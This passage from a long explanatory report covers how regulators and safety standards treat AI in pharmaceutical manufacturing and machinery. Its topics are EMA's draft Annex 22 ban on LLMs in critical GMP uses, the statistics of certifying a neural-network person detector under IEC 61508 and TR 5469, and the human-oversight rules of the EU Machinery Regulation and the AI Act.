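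The ban also treats very different tasks alike. Drapeau contrasts an LLM that finds and summarises old deviations for a human investigator with one that determines the probable cause of a new deviation. In the first task, the investigator still draws the conclusion and can open the original records. If handling deviations counts as critical, the draft excludes both.

Drapeau doubts that the ban on LLMs will survive, but he also gives better reasons for it than variation. A manufacturer cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. An LLM's explanation of its answer is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached that answer. An LLM can assign a high probability to each word of a false statement, so an "undecided" threshold may not catch the error. A supplier that hosts the model may also change it without the manufacturer noticing.

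If EMA dropped the ban and kept the other controls, many LLMs would still fail the requirements for independent test data, explanation and change control. A workable risk-based rule would need different evidence for LLMs, such as performance on newly written cases and a contract that freezes the model version.

A ban by type of AI is also easier to enforce. An inspector can usually tell whether a system contains an LLM, but judging whether its safeguards are adequate takes expertise and time. IFPMA itself warns that time pressure and technical complexity could cause misunderstandings during inspections, and calls for inspector training. EMA plans training on the new annex between 2026 and 2028.

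For models that keep learning, IFPMA suggests that a manufacturer and its regulator agree in advance on the performance an updated version must reach. This would speed up the approval of updates, but the agreement would protect patients only if each version were still tested before use.

US regulators have taken another approach. Drapeau describes draft guidance, issued by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2025, that sets out seven steps for assessing whether a model is credible for a defined use. The FDA has also applied its existing rules to generative AI. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab for relying too heavily on AI to create drug specifications, procedures and production records. According to *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*,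 the company had apparently used the documents without further review. It has since stopped producing drugs. The case shows that a regulator can act without a ban on LLMs, though the FDA acted only after the documents were in use.

### The June 2026 workshop and the timetable

EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather evidence on whether manufacturers could control generative AI well enough for GMP work. Experts gave presentations on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed them in a closed session on the second. Before the workshop, Cuddy told O'Connell that the group had to decide whether the text could focus on a model's impact and ways to reduce its risks, instead of on whether the model is deterministic or probabilistic.

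On its event page *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how reliably guardrails (controls that block or flag bad outputs) can stop an LLM's false statements from affecting production. It also asked how much human oversight would still be necessary, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever guardrails and oversight are in place. A "yes" to the last question would support a narrower ban, on particular decisions instead of whole types of model.

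Industry associations supplied the lead speaker on all six workshop topics, according to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026). EMA had also invited academics and other regulators. The speakers' knowledge of factories is useful, but the drafting group would also need test results. In its questions, EMA asked for both validation data and failure analyses.

The workshop did not change the draft. In February 2026, EMA expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. The inspectors' work plan sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for giving the Commission a final text, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, put publication in early 2027. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, so the exclusion of LLMs from critical applications remained a proposal.

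The final version may also contain more on training data. The draft has detailed rules for test data but no section on training data, and many respondents asked for one that also covers bias. Cuddy said the drafting group was considering how to respond. A factory now training a model to inspect tablets would be prudent to record where its images came from and which presses, lamps and defects they cover.

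## A learned safety function: why certification is difficult

For one type of defect, the tablet model could pass its test with 299 correct results in a row. A model that must stop a robot before it hits someone needs far more evidence, because functional safety standards may allow it less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The restriction here covers any AI that performs a safety function, whatever the type of model, and does not affect AI elsewhere in the factory.

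In an invented example, a robot arm stacks heavy castings in a cell fenced on three sides. Workers enter through the open side to clear jams. Cameras above the cell send images to a neural network, a machine-learning model that passes data through layers of simple calculations. When the network detects a person, the system stops the arm. No one has time to approve the stop, so the network's role is not advisory.

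### How the standards judge the camera

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety in electrical and programmable systems. According to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), it has two fundamental principles: an engineering life cycle that finds and removes design errors, and a probabilistic analysis of failures. *AI at work* (2021) highlights two more specific standards for machinery, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849.

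An assessment starts with the hazard, which here is an arm that can crush a worker. Under ISO 13849, the protection the cell needs depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The arm could kill someone and moves too fast to dodge, but workers enter only briefly, a few times per shift. The cell therefore needs performance level d on a scale from a to e. If workers spent much of the shift in the cell, it would need level e.

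These levels correspond to safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508. For functions that operate continuously, or that the machine needs more than once a year, the limits are:

| Safety integrity level | Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 2 | d | At least 10⁻⁷ and below 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | e | At least 10⁻⁸ and below 10⁻⁷ | 1,142 years |

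Some failures come from random hardware faults, such as a camera that freezes or a memory chip that wears out. Engineers estimate the rate of these faults from component data. Suppose the cameras and computer fail dangerously twice in a million hours, and built-in tests catch 90 per cent of those faults in time to stop the arm. The remaining rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is within the SIL 2 band. The standards also cover the system's structure, including whether a single fault could disable the stop.

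A neural network does not make this part of the assessment much harder. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of TR 5469, the ISO/IEC technical report on AI in safety functions. It cites research showing that deep neural networks have low vulnerability to soft errors, which are temporary hardware faults such as a flipped bit. Engineers can check a particular network by deliberately corrupting individual parameters and observing the effect.

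The main difficulty is systematic faults, which are mistakes in the design. Every copy of the system has them and fails whenever the same conditions arise. If the network cannot recognise a person crouching behind a casting, it will miss that person every time, in every cell that uses it, and a second identical system would miss them too. IEC 61508 addresses such mistakes by requiring stricter development methods at higher SILs, including precise specifications, reviews and tests of the code. It does not assign a failure rate to these mistakes.

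Conventional certification methods work well for a light curtain, a row of beams that stops a machine when something interrupts one of them. An engineer can write that rule down and trace it to the circuit or line of code that carries it out. TR 5469 explains why this is harder with a learned model. If the model detects people, training images take the place of a specification, so nobody has written down what counts as a person. Engineers also cannot fix one weakness separately, because training on added images of crouching people may change how the network responds to people carrying boxes. Tests based on the structure of the code reveal little, because the network runs largely the same code for every image.

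*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, describes the result as a gap between AI and conventional good practice. It recommends closing the gap with alternative safety arguments, and taking a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. One possible argument is to run the whole system long enough to show statistically that it rarely fails. TR 5469 calls this relatively novel for AI, because safety engineers have generally used such statistics for random hardware faults and for software with a long record of use.

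### How long a test would take

Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). If a test ends without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which such a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

To show that the rate is below 10⁻⁶, the manufacturer therefore needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A year has 8,760 hours, so this takes 342 machine-years, or nearly three and a half years with a hundred robots running day and night. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ takes ten times as long, or 34 years with the same robots.

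If one dangerous failure occurred, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and the test would need about 4.7 million hours. That figure applies only if the manufacturer leaves the fault in place, because retraining the network to fix it would create a new version to test.

Many of the hours also provide no evidence about whether the network detects people, because nobody is in the cell. If one worker enters per hour, 3 million hours contain 3 million entries, and the network has to detect the person in all of them. The manufacturer could stage entries, but at 200 a day, 3 million would still take 41 years.

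Testing on recorded images is much faster. For functions that detect people, TR 5469 suggests a large image database whose size depends on the target failure rate and the confidence required. However, a hundred video frames of one worker entering the cell do not count as a hundred independent tests. Simulation can add scenes that would be too dangerous to stage, but the manufacturer first has to show that the simulated images are realistic enough, including in low light if the system will be used on a night shift.

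The manufacturer can also choose its test scenes more systematically. Suppose it identifies six types of clothing, five lighting conditions, five postures, four ways in which a casting might hide part of the body, and three levels of dirt on the lens. These give 1,800 combinations. One method in TR 5469 is to cover every pair of values, such as grey overalls at dusk, which could take as few as 30 scenes. But those scenes could miss a fault that appears only when someone in grey overalls crouches at dusk. Covering every group of three values would take at least 150 scenes. This approach finds gaps that millions of similar entries could miss, but it does not give a failure rate.

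A light curtain can be sold without a test of 342 machine-years because engineers understand from its design when it will detect an obstruction, and can calculate how often its parts will fail. They do not have that understanding of the network, so the manufacturer has to rely on the long test. Better evidence about how the network works, or a separate device that limits the harm the network can cause, would reduce that reliance.

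### Changes in lighting, clothing and software

Even a completed test applies only to the conditions in which it took place. According to TR 5469, the statistics rest on the key assumption that the test data resemble what the system will encounter in use. Inputs can move away from the training data, for example when the lighting changes, which engineers call data drift.

Suppose the network misses one entry in 10 million in daylight and one in 1,000 under lamps on winter evenings, but the manufacturer tests it only in daylight. The test would probably finish without a failure. If the evening shift works eight hours under lamps and one worker enters per hour, however, the network would miss someone about every 125 days. Testing a hundred robots would not reveal the problem if all of them were tested in daylight.

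New clothing can have the same effect. If everyone in the training images wore blue overalls, the network may have learned to treat blue as a sign of a person. If the factory then switches to grey overalls, which look more like the castings, the earlier hours with blue overalls are weak evidence that the network still works.

The correct response can change while the images stay the same. If the factory speeds up the arm, the arm needs a longer distance to stop, so a person who was far enough away last week may now be too close. TR 5469 gives a similar example and calls it concept drift, a change in the relationship between the input and the right output.

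A software update affects the count of test hours more directly, because those hours were run on the old version. A manufacturer that released a new model every year would need 342 robots running continuously to finish the SIL 2 test before the next release. It could carry over some of the earlier evidence if it showed that the change did not affect detection, but this is hard to show for a retrained network. The IET recommends that manufacturers control changes to data, operating systems and third-party code as well as to the AI algorithm. A new image-processing library, for example, could slightly alter the pictures before they reach the network.

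### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

ISO and IEC published TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, in January 2024, and the British standards body BSI lists it as "current". The report gives an example of how to classify AI by its effect on a safety function and by how well existing safety methods fit it. The usage levels below are from TR 5469, but the robot cell examples are invented.

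| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make automated decisions | The network detects a person and stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make automated decisions | A model diagnoses a fading camera |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An LLM drafts the program that stops the arm |
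| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | An LLM drafts a diagnostic program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model plans movements that may trigger more safety stops |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A model on a separate network forecasts gearbox wear |

The technology classes depend on the available methods. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. The scheme allows only static models at every level except D.

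TR 5469 includes a worked example much like the robot cell. Cameras around a mobile robot feed a neural network, which estimates how far away each part of the scene is. Conventional software turns these estimates into a three-dimensional view, checks it for safety violations and sends a stop signal to the motor if it finds one. The network falls under usage level A1. It is in Class II because its developers can identify methods for assessing properties such as robustness and the effect of a new environment. A particular Class II network could still fail that assessment.

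An advisory display would normally be at level C or D. However, TR 5469 covers AI in protective systems and in their development, and offers no method for AI that reduces risk by giving information to users. A manufacturer can therefore place a display in the scheme only by analogy.

In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of the German occupational safety institute IFA criticised a draft of the scheme. They objected that the usage levels ignore the actual risk of the application, so a network that protects someone from a bruise and one that protects someone from a fatal blow could both be A1. They also objected that the classes depend on compliance with safety standards, although the report was written because those standards lacked guidance on AI. The published version keeps both features, but adds that factors such as explainability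 and the complexity of the environment are highly relevant to classification. This partly meets their request to consider the technology itself.

TR 5469 gives information, not requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim that a camera complies with it. ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part successor, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as setting requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI used to develop or verify safety functions. Manufacturers would use it with existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* covers Part 2, which gives guidance on the same subjects. Part 3 contains examples. According to ISO/IEC, the planned series covers all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, gives details on machine learning, and offers general advice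 on how security threats can affect safety.

The work was still unfinished in 2026. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed on 11 April, according to the Serbian standards body's catalogue. A manufacturer designing a camera now can use the drafts to prepare, but the final requirements may differ. The technical specification would not replace legal approval, which in the EU falls under separate machinery rules.

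### A conventional channel around the AI

A factory can use AI in the cell without certifying the network if a conventional device performs the safety function and the AI does something else. *AI at work* notes that an earlier ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI recommended only this approach for safety-critical functions, with classic devices such as light barriers.

In the robot cell, a laser scanner could monitor the open side and cut power to the arm's motors through a safety relay. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If the system takes half a second to detect the person and stop the arm, the person covers 0.8 metres. The protected zone therefore has to extend at least 0.8 metres beyond the arm's reach, plus an allowance for an outstretched hand. The arm also needs brakes that hold the casting when the power goes off.

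An AI could then plan the arm's movements without being responsible for the stop. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) classes a safety monitor of this kind as assurance for the whole system, not for the learned component. The manufacturer has to prove that the scanner works, which it can do with ordinary methods, and that the AI cannot disable the scanner.

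The cameras could stay as an extra precaution if they can only request a stop and never cancel one from the scanner. If the network then misses a person, the scanner still stops the arm, and a false alarm only interrupts production. But if the factory relies on the cameras so that it can shrink the scanner's zone and save space, the cameras protect the area that the scanner no longer covers, and the network is part of the safety function again.

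A conventional controller can also limit the AI's movements, which is sometimes called a safety cage. Some process plants apply similar limits to setpoints. A fixed boundary is not enough for a moving arm, because the arm needs room to stop. An arm that brakes evenly from 2 metres per second in 0.3 seconds travels another 0.3 metres. At half the speed and with the same braking force, it travels only 7.5 centimetres. A fixed boundary that stops the fast arm in time would stop the slow one needlessly early, so the controller has to calculate the limit from both position and speed. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict an AI so much that it merely imitates the limiter, and the factory gains nothing from using it.

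The AI can still affect safety by making the conventional device act more often. Suppose a limiter fails to respond once in every 10,000 times the arm reaches the boundary. If a conventional program takes the arm there once a month, the limiter will fail about once every 833 years. If an AI takes it there once an hour because working close to the boundary saves time, the limiter will fail about once every 14 months. This is why TR 5469 puts an AI that changes the number of demands on a safety system at level C, not D.

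Another option is to use several neural networks and compare their outputs. This helps much less if the networks make the same mistakes. To make that less likely, TR 5469 suggests using different development teams, training data and sensors. A laser scanner is unaffected by a weakness in recognising clothing, because it can detect an obstruction without recognising a person.

The scanner stops the arm whenever anyone comes close, so it cannot support work in which a person and a robot share the same space. This is the work for which manufacturers most want adaptive robots.

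### The Fraunhofer IKS and Hitachi robot

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes work for Hitachi in which the German research institute simulated a robot arm that moved a cube to a target while a person entered the workspace in various ways. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns through trial and error, to train the AI that planned the arm's path. This training could not guarantee that the arm would avoid the person.

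The researchers first listed general AI risks and analysed how each could affect the robot. They then built an "AI Safety Envelope" around the path planner, with measures that protect, monitor or check the AI function while it runs. The design follows the kind of architecture that TR 5469 recommends, but Fraunhofer IKS does not specify whether the envelope has its own sensors or relies entirely on conventional software. The envelope may therefore be less independent than the laser scanner in the robot cell.

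The team ran 10,000 scenarios in Webots, a robot simulator, and recorded how often the arm completed a scenario safely and how often it completed its task. Every safety measure improved safety, and the combination did better than any measure alone, which suggests that the measures addressed different risks. The envelope also stopped the arm in some scenarios that the AI would have completed safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but publishes neither the safety rate nor the success rate, so manufacturers cannot judge whether they would agree.

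Even a test with no unsafe outcomes in 10,000 independent scenarios would have been far from enough for SIL 2. The 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of an unsafe outcome would be 3 in 10,000 per scenario. If a person entered the workspace once an hour, there could be up to 3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour, 300 times the SIL 2 limit. And the bound would apply to a real factory only if the simulated people moved like real workers and the simulated sensors made realistic errors.

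The project is therefore evidence that an envelope can make a learned controller safer in simulation. Fraunhofer IKS also claims that the architecture "ensures the safe use of AI functions", and Hitachi calls the results a robust foundation for other safety-critical fields. Neither organisation supports its claim with a test on a physical robot, a certificate or a failure rate per hour.

### When a display becomes safety-related

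The network can remain part of the safety function even without a connection to the motor. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) includes decision-support tools whose wrong results may affect safety among the systems to which IEC 61508 can apply. A display with no write access can meet that description.

Suppose the factory uses the cameras only for a screen outside the cell that shows "empty" or "occupied". Before restarting the arm, the operator is supposed to walk to the open side and look in. At first, the operator does this every time. After the screen has been right for months, the operator only glances at it before pressing the restart button.

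Relying on the screen alone can greatly increase the risk. Suppose the arm is due to restart 20 times a day and someone is still inside the cell on one occasion in 200, or about once every ten days. Suppose also that the screen wrongly shows "empty" on one in 100 of those occasions, and that an operator who looks into the cell misses the person one time in ten, the rate HSE gives for operators responding in a well-designed system. If the two errors are independent, the arm restarts with someone inside about once in 27 years. If the operator relies on the screen alone, this happens about once in 2.7 years.

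When the operator stops looking, the rate of dangerous restarts rises tenfold, to about 4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, or 40 times the SIL 2 limit, although the software, the permissions and the written procedure are unchanged. Even with both checks, the rate is four times the limit, so the cell needs a conventional safeguard, such as a key that the arm needs to restart and that workers take with them when they enter.

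Missing information can also lead a person to override a system that is behaving correctly. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know there is ice on the road and takes over from a self-driving car because it seems to be going too slowly. In the robot cell, a technician might similarly cancel a slow mode because the display does not show that a camera has detected someone behind the castings.

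To find out how much it depends on the screen, the factory can ask what would happen if the screen showed "empty" while someone was inside the cell. If the key would still prevent a restart, the screen is a convenience, and level C or D is a reasonable fit. If restarting the arm depends only on the operator believing the screen, the factory is using the screen as part of a safety function, and A2 is the closer level. A trial shift with the screen off would help show which is true, because staff who no longer look into the cell would have trouble restarting the arm.

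## Machinery sold in the European Union: autonomy within set limits

A robot maker selling its machines in the EU has to comply with machinery law, whatever technical standards it follows. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers powered equipment with at least one moving part, and safety components sold separately, including software. The arm that stacks castings is therefore machinery, but the gear furnace is machinery only if it has powered moving parts, such as a conveyor.

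The regulation allows AI to do more than advise. A control system may act without a person's approval, but the regulation limits what the machine may do and how far it may change its own behaviour. An outside body must also assess learning systems that perform a safety function. The regulation does not restrict write access as such and has no special rule for LLMs.

### Limits on machines that learn

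Some of the rules apply only to machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operate with varying levels of autonomy. The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The phrase clearly covers a robot that keeps adjusting its movements based on experience after it is sold, but it may not cover a machine whose model stays fixed after sale.

One argument for leaving static models out is that manufacturers must assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, and a static model does not evolve in use. A regulator could reply that the model's behaviour is at least partly self-evolving because it came from training rather than from a programmer. In April 2026, an editorial group with a subgroup on AI was still drafting a guide to the regulation, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission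 Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The guide will not be binding, so a court may eventually have to settle the question.

The main rules for control systems are in section 1.2.1 of Annex III. The examples below apply them to the robot cell.

| Requirement | Machines covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the machine nor an operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard | All | The arm may not learn a speed at which it can no longer stop in time |
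| The machine can log interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload | All | The log shows when the factory updated the software that stops the arm |
| The machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space | Self-evolving | The arm may not take a shortcut over a walkway |
| The machine can record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year | Self-evolving | The data shows why the software let the arm keep moving |
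| Correction must be possible at all times | Self-evolving | A technician can restore an earlier version of the path planner |

The rule on settings still allows a machine to learn. The arm could learn to open its gripper slightly earlier if that created no hazard. But if it learned to move 20 per cent faster, its stopping distance would grow by 44 per cent, from 30 to 43 centimetres. The control system has to block this change unless the protected zone is already large enough.

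The manufacturer defines the task and the movement space. A broad definition gives the AI more freedom, but the manufacturer then has to assess the risks of everything the machine might do within it. The task limits the AI as well as the space does. For example, an arm that learned to save time by throwing castings onto the stack might stay within its movement space, but it would no longer be doing the task the manufacturer had assessed.

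The regulation does not require separate, non-AI equipment to enforce these limits, so it is less strict than bounded closed-loop control. But faults and errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. A conventional limiter is probably the easiest way to meet that requirement, because it is hard to show that a neural network rarely fails.

Section 1.2.1 provides for a right to correct a machine but does not specify who must be able to make the correction, how quickly, or whether the machine has to stop first. It also does not require anyone to watch the machine while it learns. A manufacturer could reasonably provide a way to stop the machine, switch off learning and return to a tested version.

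The two records exist only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Section 1.2.1 gives injured workers and union safety representatives no right to see them. If an authority investigates a near miss 14 months later, the decision data may be gone, although the five-year log should still show which safety software the machine was running.

Annex III also makes a general exception to its mandatory requirements. Where the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer has to come as close to it as possible. A maker of learning robots might try to rely on this exception, but the argument would be weak if a laser scanner or a fence could provide the protection that the robot's neural network could not.

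### Starting without a person

An advisory-only rule would require a person to decide when a machine starts. Section 1.2.3 similarly allows a machine to start, or restart after a stop, only when someone deliberately operates a control. It makes an exception for automatic mode, in which a machine may start, restart or change its operating conditions without intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation.

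Under this exception, the same automatic restart can be legal in one machine and illegal in another. A stacking robot that pauses when it runs out of castings may restart without approval when the next one arrives, provided the fence is closed and nobody can be inside. The AI-written program that restarted a motor as soon as somebody closed the guard would not qualify, because an operator's hand could still be in the machine.

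Under the regulation, most machines must have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The emergency stop must back up other protection, not replace it, so a manufacturer cannot leave the arm unguarded and rely on an operator to stop it in time.

### Supervisors of mobile machines

Chapter 3 of Annex III adds rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless truck that moves pallets around a warehouse. Such a truck must perform its essential safety functions without permanent operator interaction. Depending on the risk assessment, it must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both.

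Where relevant, the truck also needs a supervisory function, which lets a person check on it remotely. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the truck's operation, movement and position, and an alert when something unforeseen or dangerous requires intervention. The truck must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

The supervisor can use this function only to stop the truck, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. They can give these commands only when they can see the truck and its working area, directly or through a camera, and when its protective devices are working. The truck must keep performing its safety functions while it carries out the commands, so a mistaken "start" should not make it drive into someone.

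This is almost the reverse of advisory use, because the truck decides where to go and the law limits what the person can tell it to do. The limits probably exist because a remote supervisor sees less than someone standing beside the truck and may respond too late.

The regulation defines the supervisory function as "non permanent" surveillance, so the supervisor does not have to watch continuously, although the function must always be active. The section on supervision sets no response time and no maximum number of trucks per person, so one supervisor could receive alerts from 30 trucks. The manufacturer would have to consider that workload in its risk assessment, and the regulation's ergonomics rules include avoiding monitoring that requires long periods of concentration.

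### When an outside body must assess the machine

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. Annex I lists the exceptions, and Part A of the list always requires a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has approved to assess products. Part A includes two kinds of learned system:

- safety components, sold separately, whose self-evolving behaviour relies on machine learning to perform a safety function
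- machines with built-in systems of this kind, although the notified body has to assess only those systems and not the rest of the machine

The manufacturer can choose from three procedures. In a type examination, the notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches it. Under full quality assurance, the notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality system for design and production. Unit verification covers a single machine, which suits a robot cell built for one factory.

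Part B lists products such as certain presses, circular saws and devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these products without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has formally recognised) that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise, these products also need a notified body. For machines on neither list, the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment, a procedure called internal production control.

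The undefined term "self-evolving" matters most here. If a static neural network does not count as self-evolving, a camera that uses one is in Part B because it detects people. The company selling it would probably still need a notified body, because it is unlikely to find a harmonised standard that covers every requirement for a neural network. According to the European Commission, officials reviewed about 670 existing standards and will restrict their recognition where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI.

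But if a robot maker builds the same network into its own arm and never sells it separately, the network is not a safety component as the regulation defines one. Industrial robots are not listed in Annex I either. If static models do not count as self-evolving, the robot maker could do its own assessment of the network, even though a person the network fails to detect might die. The broader reading of "self-evolving" would prevent this.

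### From risk assessment to withdrawal

Before selling the robot, the manufacturer assesses its risks, including those from foreseeable misuse and from behaviour the robot is intended to learn later. The manufacturer must first remove hazards through design, then add protection against those that remain, and finally warn users about any risks that are left. It cannot just warn users to keep clear of the arm if it could have fitted a fence.

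The manufacturer then prepares technical documentation, completes the assessment procedure and signs a declaration that the robot meets the requirements. It must do all this before applying the CE marking, which indicates compliance with EU product law. If a notified body took part, its number usually follows the mark, so a mark without a number normally means that no outside body assessed the machine.

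The documentation must remain available to national authorities for at least ten years. Authorities may request source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. This power is less useful for a neural network than for a PLC program, because the network's code does not show what it has learned. An investigator would also need the trained parameters and the test results.

If an authority has sufficient reason to believe that a machine is dangerous, it evaluates the machine and can require the manufacturer to correct any violation. If the manufacturer does not, the authority must restrict or ban sales, withdraw the machine from the supply chain, or recall machines that customers already have. It informs the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and every member state must take appropriate action.

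Authorities can also act against a machine that meets all the requirements but still presents a risk. This matters for AI because a robot could pass its assessment and later fail in a situation the tests did not cover. Each member state sets its own penalties, which may include criminal penalties for serious violations.

A factory legally becomes the manufacturer of a machine it did not build if it makes a "substantial modification" to it. This is an unplanned change that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and therefore requires certain kinds of new protection. For example, a factory might add path-planning software that makes an old robot faster, and then have to add a second scanner and reprogram the safety controls. The factory would have to assess the affected machine and take responsibility for its compliance. If the existing protection were enough for the new movements, the change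 would probably not count as substantial.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the AI gives recommendations.

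Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to the idea of a qualified supervisor, although time is not among the requirements. Deployers must also monitor the system and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

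Neither article generally requires a person to approve each action. An AI could stop a robot by itself and still satisfy Article 14 if people could understand and override it where appropriate. But the override needs careful design. If an operator could cancel every stop, someone in a hurry might restart the robot while a colleague was still inside the cell.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. AI in a product normally counts as high-risk under the act if product law requires outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the regulated product itself. A model that only helps a machine use less electricity would usually not be high-risk.

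### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of most of the AI Act on 27 July 2026 by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the act's Annex I. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the act's full high-risk rules apply directly to Section A products, such as toys and medical devices. The EU relies on each sector's legislation to include AI requirements for Section B products, such as cars and aircraft.

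Articles 14 and 26 will therefore not apply directly to an AI safety component in a machine. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given by the Parliament and the Council. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

The new requirements must reflect the act's rules on risk management, data, accuracy, human oversight (including Article 14), quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Article 26 is not among these rules, so the Commission has to carry over the manufacturer's duty to make oversight possible, but does not have to carry over the factory's duty to appoint competent people to do it.

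Other laws may partly fill this gap. Employers have a general duty to protect workers, and the Machinery Regulation lets member states set rules for the safe use of machines. A country could, for example, require a trained supervisor for robots that learn, as long as the rule did not require changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation. Protection could then differ between countries, because each could set its own rules.

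Some AI systems in a factory can still fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules after the move to Section B. The Act separately lists high-risk uses, including some in employment and critical infrastructure, and the rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027. If software in a robot cell also rated how fast each worker cleared jams, the rating function could fall under the rules for high-risk employment uses, including Articles 14 and 26.

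In August 2026, Ståhl and Romani reported in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the Commission had launched a proposal to add the AI requirements, but that nobody yet knew exactly how each AI Act requirement would appear in the Machinery Regulation. Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but not rewrite it. They have two months to object, and either can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the text by around the start of April 2028, and manufacturers would need it much earlier to redesign their products.

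### The dispute over double assessment

Machinery manufacturers lobbied for simpler rules, mainly arguing that two laws would cover the same machine. If a robot used a neural network to detect people, its maker might have had to assess the risk of missing a person under the Machinery Regulation and then assess the same network under the AI Act. The maker would also have needed to follow two sets of standards and demonstrate its quality management under both laws. The European Union accepted that the laws might overlap and cited the specific nature of machinery as a reason for a separate approach.

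Ståhl and Romani, who present the position of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The Act did let manufacturers include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management systems, and the Machinery Regulation allows a single declaration of conformity to cover several laws. These provisions would have reduced paperwork, but companies would still have had to reconcile two sets of definitions and requirements.

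Lawmakers could also have left machinery in Section A. For products that remain there, the July 2026 regulation lets the Commission switch off individual AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. Doing the same for machinery would have kept the AI Act's requirements in force wherever the Machinery Regulation had no equivalent.

Ståhl and Romani warn that the change leaves machinery without an equivalent AI-specific regime until the delegated act arrives. This is true of requirements such as data governance, but the move to Section B is only one cause. The July 2026 regulation also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so Articles 14 and 26 would not have covered machinery's safety components before that date even if machinery had stayed in Section A.

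They are more concerned about what happens afterwards. If the Commission misses the deadline or adopts weak requirements, the AI Act's rules will not automatically fill the gap. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, makes a similar point in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Lawmakers intended to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

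Until the Commission recognises machinery standards for AI, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards to show that they meet the AI requirements of the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani accept that this gives some continuity, but point out that a standard cannot create a legal duty that the law does not contain. The AI Act's standards are also late, which was one reason for postponing the Act's rules.

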